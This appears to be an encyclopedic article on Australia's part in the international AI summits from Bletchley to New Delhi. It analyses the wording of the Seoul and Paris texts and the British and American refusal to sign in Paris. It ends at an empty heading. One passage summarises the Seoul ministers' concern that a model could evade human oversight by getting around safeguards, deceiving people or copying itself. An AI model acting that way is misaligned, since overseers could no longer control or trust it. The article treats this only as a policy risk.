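# The Albanese government at the Seoul and Paris AI summits

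## The AI summits and Australia's position before Seoul

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South.

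Australia, under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, has backed the AI summits throughout. At Seoul it agreed to all three documents that governments issued and said it would join an international network of AI safety institutes, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024). In February 2025 it signed the Paris statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. By then it was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), according to the department's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. How far these steps committed the government depends on the kind of text a summit produces, and on what Australia had already signed at Bletchley and promised at home.

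### Why Britain called the first summit

The British government was particularly worried about what it called frontier AI. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published before the meeting, used the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, meaning those that handle many kinds of task at least as well as the best systems then in existence. The definition contains no fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so the category changes as models improve, and a system at the frontier in November 2023 is well behind it now.

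The organisers planned to focus mainly on two dangers. The first was misuse, such as someone using an AI model to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control, in which an advanced system might act against the values and intentions of its builders. The organisers argued that models many times more powerful might arrive soon, that even developers struggled to predict what such models could do, and that governments needed to start talking before they arrived. They also worried about bias, misinformation and mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and domestic processes were better suited to dealing with those problems.

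The Bletchley Park summit's organisers planned for around 100 participants, but the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that about 150 representatives attended.

### Leaders, ministers and the texts they agree

Both Bletchley and Seoul combined a broad meeting with a much smaller one. On 1 November 2023, all 28 countries present and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The next day, a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union, ten countries including Australia, and ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, which had agreed to the declaration, is not listed.

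The Seoul summit again had separate meetings for leaders and ministers. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired the leaders' meeting online on 21 May 2024, and the ministers met in person the following day. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting. A leaders' text from these summits therefore carries fewer names than a ministers' text, and most of them are those of American allies and partners.

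Neither kind is a treaty, which creates obligations in international law, usually once each state has ratified it. A summit declaration records what governments say they believe and intend, and has no legal force. The wording of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK Government published in 2023, makes this fairly plain. Its signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". They attach "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to their undertakings five times, and twice allow for differences in national circumstances and legal frameworks. The text has no ratification clause, no body to monitor compliance and no penalty, and the only firm date it gives is 2024, when the signatories plan to meet again.

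Several participants said that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and the chair's summary listed the idea among more ambitious policies for later summits. It also welcomed separate negotiations at the Council of Europe on what would be the first intergovernmental treaty on AI. By 2026 the summit texts had become more explicit about what was voluntary. The New Delhi declaration, in the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs published with Australia among the endorsers, describes the guidelines and principles the endorsers hope to advance as "voluntary and non-binding".

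Australian press coverage was mixed on the significance of the Bletchley text. AAP's *Pact puts handbrake on 'defining technology of our age'* described a contest between governments and big technology companies. Information Age's *Australia signs international AI agreement* described a broad set of statements, which is closer to what the document contains. Still, a declaration without legal force can matter politically, because other governments and domestic critics can hold a signatory to its words. Critics later accused Australia of breaking a promise made at Seoul, a political charge that no court or treaty body could hear.

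### What an AI safety institute is for

The most concrete result of the Bletchley summit was the AI safety institute, a new kind of government-backed technical organisation that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain launched one at the summit and the United States announced another. The rationale was that governments could not judge developers' safety claims without their own technical staff. The British institute's first task was to have its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, which companies expected to release in 2024.

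In a statement from the smaller meeting on 2 November, the participating governments said they planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public capability for testing and other safety research. They also recognised a growing role in seeing that outside evaluators examine frontier models, but only for models developed within their own countries. None of the ten companies at the meeting was Australian. A country where people only used frontier models was still responsible for protecting its citizens, and could hope to receive other governments' test results where sharing them was safe. Britain offered to help partners build their own capability.

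The statement gave Australia a reason to acquire some testing expertise but stopped well short of requiring an institute. Australia had not announced one by the end of the Seoul summit. By then, CSIS reported, Japan, South Korea and Canada had all announced institutes, and the European Union had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job.

### Australia at Bletchley

Australia sent Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, and Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science. In *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Husic announced that Australia had signed alongside the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. He also committed Australia to sharing expertise with the new British institute, and said that Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, would sit on the panel overseeing an international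 report on the science of AI safety. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead the writing of the report.

In the same week, Australia joined a different declaration, initiated by the United States, on the military use of AI, as the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023) announced. This declaration came from a separate process, although Marles took questions on both subjects at one press conference.

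Husic gave several reasons for signing, most of them about public trust. Before he left for London, he argued in *Visit to UK to discuss global collaboration on safe and responsible AI* that AI could raise productivity only if guardrails gave people the confidence to accept it. At the summit he said that developers had to build in safety and ethics from the start because they could not add them later. In a radio interview that week (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*), he said that the days of self-regulation for technology were over and that governments could not leave AI companies to "mark their own homework". He also saw a benefit in countries acting together, because otherwise some would do nothing and others would go too far.

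Lane put it to Husic that the declaration mentioned potentially catastrophic harm but contained no policy goals. Husic replied that it was rare for governments to meet about regulating technology at all, and pointed to that week's American executive order on AI as evidence of a wider shift. This is a fair defence of the meeting, but it doesn't answer her point about the text. Asked whether Australian laws would follow within six months, he said he hoped to finish the work "in the very near future" and gave no date.

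The two ministers said little about the dangers that had led Britain to call the summit. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023), Marles agreed that early thought about long-term, existential risks was important, then turned to breaches of privacy and more sophisticated phishing. Husic mentioned people in the Australian consultations who wanted a "circuit breaker" for technology that worked against human interests, but his own examples were biased data, effects on workers, and automated decisions about who gets health care or insurance. "I'm not worried about robots taking over," he said, adding that AI-generated disinformation worried him more. The Bletchley Declaration also covers bias, privacy and deceptive content, so nothing he said contradicted it, but his emphasis was different and matched the policy his department was developing.

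Marles welcomed the British and American institutes and said Australia looked forward to working with them. Neither minister promised an Australian one. When Lane asked why Australia was taking so long to act, Husic compared the new institutes with a "responsible AI network" that CSIRO had already established to bring industry, academia and government together. He said the network was meant to improve the safety and trustworthiness of AI, which is a broader and looser job than testing frontier models before release.

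### High-risk uses and low-risk uses

Australian consultation on AI regulation began in March 2022, two months before Albanese took office, according to a ministerial briefing released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). His government opened its own round in June 2023 with two discussion papers. Prominent AI researchers were warning at the time that the technology might cause human extinction, and the television host David Koch began with that warning when he interviewed Husic (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*).

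The government received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and replied on 17 January 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response* sums up the position that Australia would take to Seoul four months later. The government wanted AI in "legitimate high-risk settings" to be safe and reliable, and people to be able to keep using it in low-risk settings "largely unimpeded". Testing, transparency and accountability measures would prevent harm in high-risk settings. The summits were part of a wider plan, in which the government also promised to clarify and strengthen existing laws and to work with other countries on safe development.

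Just before the Seoul summit, the government was still considering mandatory guardrails, although some readers had taken its response for a decision to legislate. The law firm briefing *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2024) lists milder measures than its title suggests: consultation on the case for new rules in high-risk applications, a voluntary safety standard, and talks with industry about voluntary labelling of AI-generated material. The released ministerial briefing quotes the key undertaking as a promise to "consider mandatory safeguards". The OECD's international catalogue of AI policies likewise describes a government that chose further work on its options over immediate legislation. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic presented the response as answering a public demand for stronger protections,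 and it was a step in that direction.

This approach also differed from the one at Bletchley. Australia classified AI mainly by the setting in which people use it. Software that helps decide who gets health insurance is risky because of what depends on the decision, even if the software is simple. The Bletchley agenda started from what a model can do, whoever uses it. Frontier models are hard to classify by setting because the same model can draft a shop's advertising and help an intruder write malicious code. The government knew of the problem, since submissions to its consultation had asked for guardrails against unforeseen risks from frontier models as well as for high-risk uses. Yet when the department explained the Seoul outcome in May 2024, it described the new network of institutes, which was designed to test frontier models, as part of the effort to make high-risk settings safe and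 leave low-risk ones largely alone.

### The ministers, and Albanese's part

Husic held the industry and science portfolio from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025, which covered the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The Australian safety institute and the plans for regulation in 2026 came under his successors. Senator Tim Ayres is minister for industry and innovation and minister for science, and Andrew Charlton is assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, according to their joint statement with Albanese, *AI in Australia's interests* (July 2026). Charlton represented Australia at the New Delhi summit, according to NDTV's *Australia To Promote National AI Plan At India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By then Husic was out of cabinet and had become a critic of the government's language on AI.

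Albanese himself barely appears in the records of the two summits. The Seoul Declaration and its annex are leaders' texts, and the annex, which appears in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), opens in the name of "world leaders representing Australia" and the other parties. But *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, suggests that no Australian leader took part in the online session. It omits Australia from its list of the governments that attended and describes Australia as participating "only in the outcome document". For Paris, the department's account names a deputy secretary, other members of the delegation and the ambassador to France, but no minister.

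Albanese does not appear to have said anything in public about either summit. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), his main speech on AI, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, discusses data centres, copyright, jobs, the secret ballot and the Pope's encyclical on AI, but does not mention any of the summits. *Television interview* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), from the same day, does not mention them either. He may have made a passing remark in parliament or at a press conference, but as things stand, the public record of Australia's part in Seoul and Paris consists of statements by ministers and the department.

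## What Australia endorsed at Seoul in May 2024

Australia endorsed three documents at Seoul. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The next day, 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The 27 included the first ten, as well as India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China joined the ministers' discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign the statement. It had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

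The Seoul Declaration is the most general of the three texts, all of which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished. In its nine paragraphs, the signatories called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, favoured a "risk-based approach" to governing AI, and listed the other bodies in which they would keep discussing it, from the G7 to the United Nations. The first summit, at Bletchley, had concentrated on safety, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made it unusual. The broader agenda suited Australia, which was already concentrating on high-risk uses.

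### Safety institutes in the Seoul Declaration

In paragraph 4, the signatories "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". They also "strive" to promote cooperation on safety research and to share good practice through networks of these organisations.

Taken literally, this wording requires very little of a country that has no institute. The signatories support work already under way, so a government that had started nothing did not promise to start. Because of the "and/or", a research programme or a regulator would also qualify, and Australia could have pointed to the responsible AI network at CSIRO that Husic had mentioned at Bletchley. The paragraph sets no deadline or minimum budget.

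The passage can also be read less literally. It refers to the efforts of "the participants to this Declaration", so a government that signs it gives its partners some reason to think it is making an effort of its own. On this reading, Australia accepted a loose political expectation that it would have some public body working on AI safety. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* went further and called Australia the only signatory that had not yet met its commitments, but it is hard to find a specific commitment to build an institute in the wording.

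Australian officials appear to have understood the text in roughly the looser sense. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) contains a November 2025 briefing in which officials described Australia as a signatory to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. They told their minister that announcing an institute would reaffirm Australia's "commitment to collaborate with international partners on AI safety". The department therefore accepted that signing carried some kind of commitment, but described it as a commitment to collaborate.

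### Common methods and a network

The Statement of Intent, signed by the same ten countries and the EU, is about the science of testing. In paragraph 2.3 the signatories express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, partly by trying to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable. A test's result depends a good deal on how the testers run it. Two institutes may ask the same model for help with a dangerous task and reach opposite conclusions because they worded the request differently, gave the model different tools and marked its answers by different rules. With interoperable methods, one government could rely on another's findings instead of repeating the work, which would be particularly useful to a country without an institute.

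Paragraph 2.4 lists steps that the signatories "may" take. They could strengthen each other's research and testing capacity, share information about what models can do and where they fail, and monitor harms and safety incidents. They could also exchange evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour, or jointly build new ones and the data sets needed to run them. The list also includes shared technical resources and better security for the research. The signatories qualified the sharing of model information with "as appropriate" and the joint work on evaluations with "where appropriate", so each government can withhold whatever it considers too sensitive. In paragraph 2.5 they said they intend to coordinate this work, set priorities, promote international standards and report progress, but they did not specify to whom or how often they would report.

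Paragraph 3 covers the network in a single sentence, which describes a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The sentence doesn't identify the partners or mention institutes.

British ministers presented the agreement more strongly. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* said the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" the network. It described the network as a way to bring together publicly backed institutions like Britain's own, such as those of the United States, Japan and Singapore. A shared ambition is weaker than a commitment, and "key partners" is a wider category than institutes. The difference mattered for Australia, which could be a key partner straight away but had no institute to contribute.

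### Frontier AI in the Ministerial Statement

The Ministerial Statement is longer and much more specific about frontier AI. Its paragraph 1.2 comes closer to regulation than anything else in the Seoul texts. In it, the signatories recognise their "role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available. This applies to countries where people only use such models as well as those where companies build them, so it covers Australia. A framework could be a law, but it could also be a voluntary standard or a set of guidelines. The sentence does not cover models that a developer keeps entirely to itself.

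The same paragraph includes a second role, promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models that could pose severe risks. As at Bletchley, this role covers only models developed in a signatory's own jurisdiction, so it had little bearing on Australia. The paragraph then lists factors governments might consider in judging a model's risk, including its capabilities, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the contexts in which people deploy it. Australia's domestic policy started from the context of deployment, which is one of several factors in the Ministerial Statement.

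Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 describe two kinds of severe risk. The first is that a model could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The signatories stressed the importance of acting consistently with existing treaties on those weapons, but added no new obligations. The statement does not mention cyberattacks, one of the main worries of Bletchley's organisers.

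The second risk is that a model could evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The signatories referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to do this. The distinction is useful because a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, and testers need different methods to assess each. The signatories wanted more evidence about highly agentic systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, but acknowledged that it was necessary to prevent their misuse or misalignment (the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend). Husic had said at Bletchley six months earlier that he was not worried about robots taking over, but the text his government endorsed at Seoul treats a version of that worry as a possible severe risk.

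In paragraph 1.6 the governments plan to share good practice and evaluation data sets, as appropriate, and to work together on guidelines for safety tests. They would do this through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country could again take part through a body other than an institute. They also recognise that test methods need to take account of different languages and cultures.

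The most ambitious item, in paragraph W3, is the signatories' plan to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. For example, testers might measure how much a model improves a novice's performance on tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. The threshold would be the level of improvement above which governments agree that the danger is severe unless the developer acts to reduce it. Agreement on such a level would give regulators in different countries a common trigger for action, but the signatories did not say what action should follow.

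The countries had an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, but did not commit to a completion date. The UK government's press release again used firmer language, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. They had agreed only to try to draft some, and the Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds.

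### How firm the promises were

None of this wording is legally binding, but some of it makes it easier for other governments and domestic critics to hold a signatory to account. The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest wording.

| Wording | Document and paragraph | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "note" | Seoul Declaration, 3 | The companies' safety commitments |
| "support" | Seoul Declaration, 4 | Existing efforts to create or expand institutes and similar bodies |
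| "recognize our role" | Ministerial Statement, 1.2 | Frameworks for managing frontier AI risks |
| "shared ambition" | Statement of Intent, 3 | The international network |
| "shared intent", "intend" | Statement of Intent, 2.3 and 2.5 | Compatible methods and coordinated research |
| "plan" | Ministerial Statement, 1.6 and W3 | Sharing test data, writing test guidelines, identifying thresholds |
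| "are committed to" | Ministerial Statement, 2.3, 3.2 and 3.3 | Access to AI resources, AI education, advances in AI technology |

A government can recognise a role for years without doing anything, but if it says it plans to share test data, people can check later whether it shared any. The order of the middle rows is debatable, but the position of the bottom row is not. The signatories used "committed" four times in the Ministerial Statement, all in the sections on innovation and inclusivity and never in the section on safety. The closest they came on safety was to "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports about AI risk.

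By this measure, Australia's firmest safety undertakings at Seoul were to share testing knowledge and to help work out the thresholds. The passages on institutes and regulatory frameworks, which drew more attention in Australia, are among the weaker ones.

### What the companies promised

The first row of the table concerns a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed on the first day of the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the French summit, explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently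 reduce its risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, when the British government updated the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The commitments were voluntary promises by companies, none of them Australian. Australia and the other signatories of the Declaration only "noted" them, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that a document exists without necessarily endorsing it. They did not undertake to enforce the commitments or to check whether companies kept them.

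The companies' document and the governments' document both covered risk thresholds. At the end of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work together to decide where risks become severe. Australia was responsible only for the second task, and companies could set their own limits even if governments never agreed on theirs.

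### Who represented Australia

The records conflict on whether an Australian leader joined the online session on 21 May. The Declaration opens in the name of leaders who had "gathered" that day, and its full title, as given in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), attributes it to participants attending the session. Among secondary accounts, *World leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, a Korea Times report republished by the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, says Australia's leader joined. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* also lists Australia as attending.

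The evidence that Australia did not attend is better. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Australia joined only in the outcome document, which is too specific to be an oversight. A statement from the Prime Minister of Canada lists the G7 and Singapore as attending, but not Australia. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* names the participants individually, including Kamala Harris, Justin Trudeau, Olaf Scholz and Emmanuel Macron. The only Australian it names is Mathias Cormann, a former finance minister, who was there as secretary-general of the OECD. The Korea Times list, by contrast, matches the Declaration's signatories except for the two hosts, which suggests that someone compiled it from the Declaration.

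A government could evidently endorse a Seoul text without attending. Eight of the countries that adopted the Ministerial Statement, including New Zealand and the Netherlands, are missing from the official participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Australia therefore most probably agreed to the leaders' texts without a leader in the session, but it is still a signatory.

Australia did attend the ministers' meeting in Seoul the next day. It appears on the British list and on the one in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Neither list names Australia's representative, nor does a third in Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. The Ministerial Statement begins "We, the Ministers of Australia",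 but Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, so the phrase is weak evidence that Husic or any other Australian minister went to Seoul.

### The department's promise to join the network

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources briefly explained why Australia had agreed to the three documents. It said that AI was a shared challenge to which nations were responding collectively, and that Australia supported the focus on cooperation and safety research "for the benefit of our people and economy". The department did not mention weapons, systems that evade oversight, or risk thresholds, which were the most specific things the government had just endorsed.

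The department went further than the summit texts on the international network of safety institutes. It reported that several countries had announced they would take part and said "Australia will also join this network", whereas the Statement of Intent expressed only a shared ambition. The department said it would coordinate activities across what it called Australia's AI ecosystem and would soon provide details of how Australian experts could work with their counterparts abroad. It gave no date for joining and did not mention creating an institute.

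## Why Australia's signature in Paris stood out

Australia signed the Paris statement nine months after the Seoul summit, while two of its closest allies refused. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that Australia had agreed to the closing text, and Australia is one of 58 countries on the list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the full statement. The list also includes the European Union and the African Union Commission.

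Many press reports gave higher totals. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60 countries, which is right only if the two regional bodies count as countries. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported 61 countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave both 60 and 64 signatories.

The French presidency's untidy version of the list caused part of the confusion. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries but only 57 countries, because Estonia appears twice and 15 entries are bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. Cambodia, which is on the Canadian list, is missing, perhaps because it signed late. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) quoted the Élysée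 as saying that more countries might still join.

Australia's signature in Paris stood out because Britain and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact, did not sign. Those two countries had also launched the first AI safety institutes. Every other signatory of the Seoul Declaration signed again in Paris, as did China, which had signed none of the Seoul texts.

Of the 27 countries that had adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 signed in Paris. The other six were Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, though a country's absence from the list of signatories does not prove that its government refused to sign.

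### What the Paris statement contains

The statement is short and broad. Its six priorities are wider access to AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without excessive market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international coordination on governance.

Three actions follow. The first is a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", which would support shared resources such as data, open models, computing power and training. A footnote in the Élysée version lists the nine founding members, which include Chile and Slovenia but not Australia.

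The second action is an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to study how much energy AI consumes. The signatories welcomed it and described their discussion of AI's energy use as the first at a summit, though the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as republished by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, had already encouraged companies to build efficient models and use low-power chips. The third action is a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the concrete actions were comparatively few, and there were no substantial commitments on the environment.

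The Paris statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories accept that the economic benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also pledge to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. Disinformation is the only specific danger mentioned in the paragraph.

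### What dropped out after Seoul

| Subject | Seoul texts, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | No mention |
| Risk thresholds | A plan to identify them, with proposals hoped for before Paris | No mention |
| AI safety institutes | Support for efforts to create or expand them | No mention |
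| Companies' safety commitments | "Note" | "Note" |
| Energy | Encouragement of efficient models and chips | An observatory on AI's energy use |
| Work | Support for retraining | A network of observatories |

The missing threshold proposals are the most significant gap, because ministers had hoped to have them ready for this summit. Neither the Australian department's account of the meeting nor CSIS mentions any, and Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, found no substantial commitments on safety in the final text. Officials may have exchanged unpublished drafts, but no government presented any in Paris, and none seems to have explained publicly why the plan had lapsed.

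Companies did rather better on their commitments. According to CSIS, many that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by the Paris summit, although none presented its framework there.

The scientific work that ministers had backed at Seoul also went ahead, and the first full International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, came out a week before the Paris summit. The summit's statement doesn't mention it. Discussion of safety had largely moved to the side events, where Bengio was a constant presence. CSIS wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, a slight exaggeration given the paragraph on trust and safety.

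The size of the meeting probably contributed to the vagueness. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, which CSIS thought made consensus much harder. The French also wanted a different kind of summit, one that would attract investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in AI investment in France.

### The British and American refusals

Britain and the United States did not sign, for different and in some respects opposite reasons. The BBC reported that the British government said it agreed with much of the statement but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to deal with harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

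This is a fair description of the text. The passage on governance mostly lists existing forums and calls for more dialogue, and national security does not come up. A footnote in the Élysée version restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, but it also presents this as the practice of earlier summits, so the restriction alone can't explain why Britain signed at Seoul and refused in Paris. A better explanation is that the Seoul ministers had discussed weapons and loss of human oversight, and the Paris text left both out. Days after the Paris summit, as CSIS noted, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the reason it gave for refusing.

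Not everyone believed that reason. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought Britain was aligning itself with the United States and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. They offered no direct evidence of coordination, and Britain could have sincerely objected to the text while also being glad to please an ally.

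Washington gave no immediate explanation of its position, so it has to be inferred mainly from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He also said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

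His main argument was that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that he criticised the cost of European online rules for small companies and said AI must stay free of ideological bias. He also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, an apparent reference to China.

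This argument against regulation in general doesn't show which parts of the statement the Americans disliked. Accounts of their specific objections differ. CSIS reported discomfort with the emphasis on multilateralism and with the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio also listed the environment, along with a role for the United Nations and references to existential risk. Most of these subjects are in the published text, which cites UN resolutions and a planned UN scientific panel. It doesn't mention existential risk, so if Torchio is right about that objection, it probably concerned an earlier draft.

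### Weak on safety, or usefully broader

Australia signed a text that some safety advocates wanted governments to reject. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the statement vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement did not build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and provided no tools for holding companies to account.

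Others, including Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, welcomed the move away from safety "rhetoric" about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They also saw a missed opportunity, in their case the leading democracies' failure to agree on a common approach to regulation. Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, argued in Computer Weekly that the communiqué mattered less than the money and institutions behind it, such as Current AI, the new foundation for public interest AI. Marcus also saw promise in the foundation, if it won enough support and stayed independent.

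Supporters and critics largely agree on what the document contains but disagree about how much was lost when the material on severe risks was dropped. Supporters have a good argument for including jobs, energy and access to AI, but critics have the better case on the omission of frontier risks. The Seoul ministers had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in a single text, so including those other topics did not require leaving frontier risks out.

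In Australia, Per Capita's *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* (2025) compared the statement with the Paris climate agreement. The article, which Jordan Guaio wrote for a technology news site, pointed out that most of the world's AI models and commercial AI products came from a country that had not signed. Guaio asked whether Australia could keep copying larger nations' policies or needed to invest more in its own.

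### Australia's delegation and its activities

Besides signing in Paris, Australia sat on the steering committee and in the working groups that prepared the summit's outcomes, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It also co-chaired official side events with Malaysia on safe and responsible AI in their region, and joined the observatories on work, a voluntary arrangement for exchanging knowledge that imposes no duty to regulate.

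Australia also took part in the summit's "Trust in AI" track, which covered the safety institutes, Bengio's report and the companies' commitments. Work on the Seoul agenda therefore continued in Paris, though little of it appeared in the statement. Australian officials attended a meeting of the Network during the summit.

Two Australian regulators took part in separate initiatives. One of them, the eSafety Commissioner, led Australia's part in a statement by an international partnership against gender-based online harassment and abuse. The partnership wanted gender to be integral to the summit.

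The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, signed a joint declaration with its counterparts in Britain, France, Ireland and South Korea. *Data governance and AI* (2025), published by the French regulator, CNIL, lists their commitments, which include clarifying the legal grounds on which AI developers may process personal data and working more closely with consumer and competition authorities. This was an agreement among regulators, and Britain's regulator signed it on the same day that the British government rejected the leaders' statement.

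No Australian minister appears in the records of the Paris summit, although Australia had sent two to Bletchley. The department's photograph of the delegation shows one of its deputy secretaries, Helen Wilson, with the ambassador to France, Lynette Wood, and three others whose positions are not given. Wilson was the most senior departmental official named, but the caption does not identify a head of delegation.

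No minister seems to have explained why Australia signed. The department described the statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul and reaffirming an inclusive approach to governance. It did not comment on the British and American refusals to sign, the missing thresholds or its own reasons for signing. Australia's seat on the steering committee makes the decision unsurprising, but there is no public evidence that it signed to side with Europe over Washington or to endorse the wider agenda.

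### New Delhi, February 2026

A minister did go to the next summit, in New Delhi. Charlton (2026) wrote in *20 years of partnership* that he was leading the Australian delegation, and in *Speech to AI Summit* he used the shearers' strikes of the 1890s to argue that workers needed a say in how employers adopt AI. The Australia Today's *Australian firms secure key deals through AI impact summit in India* reported that he also met the Indian and Canadian technology ministers. Australia endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China, and this time the United States and Britain did too. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The declaration does not use the word "safety", but it has a short passage on secure and trusted AI that favours voluntary, industry-led measures.

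## Australia in the Network, and the dispute over its missing institute

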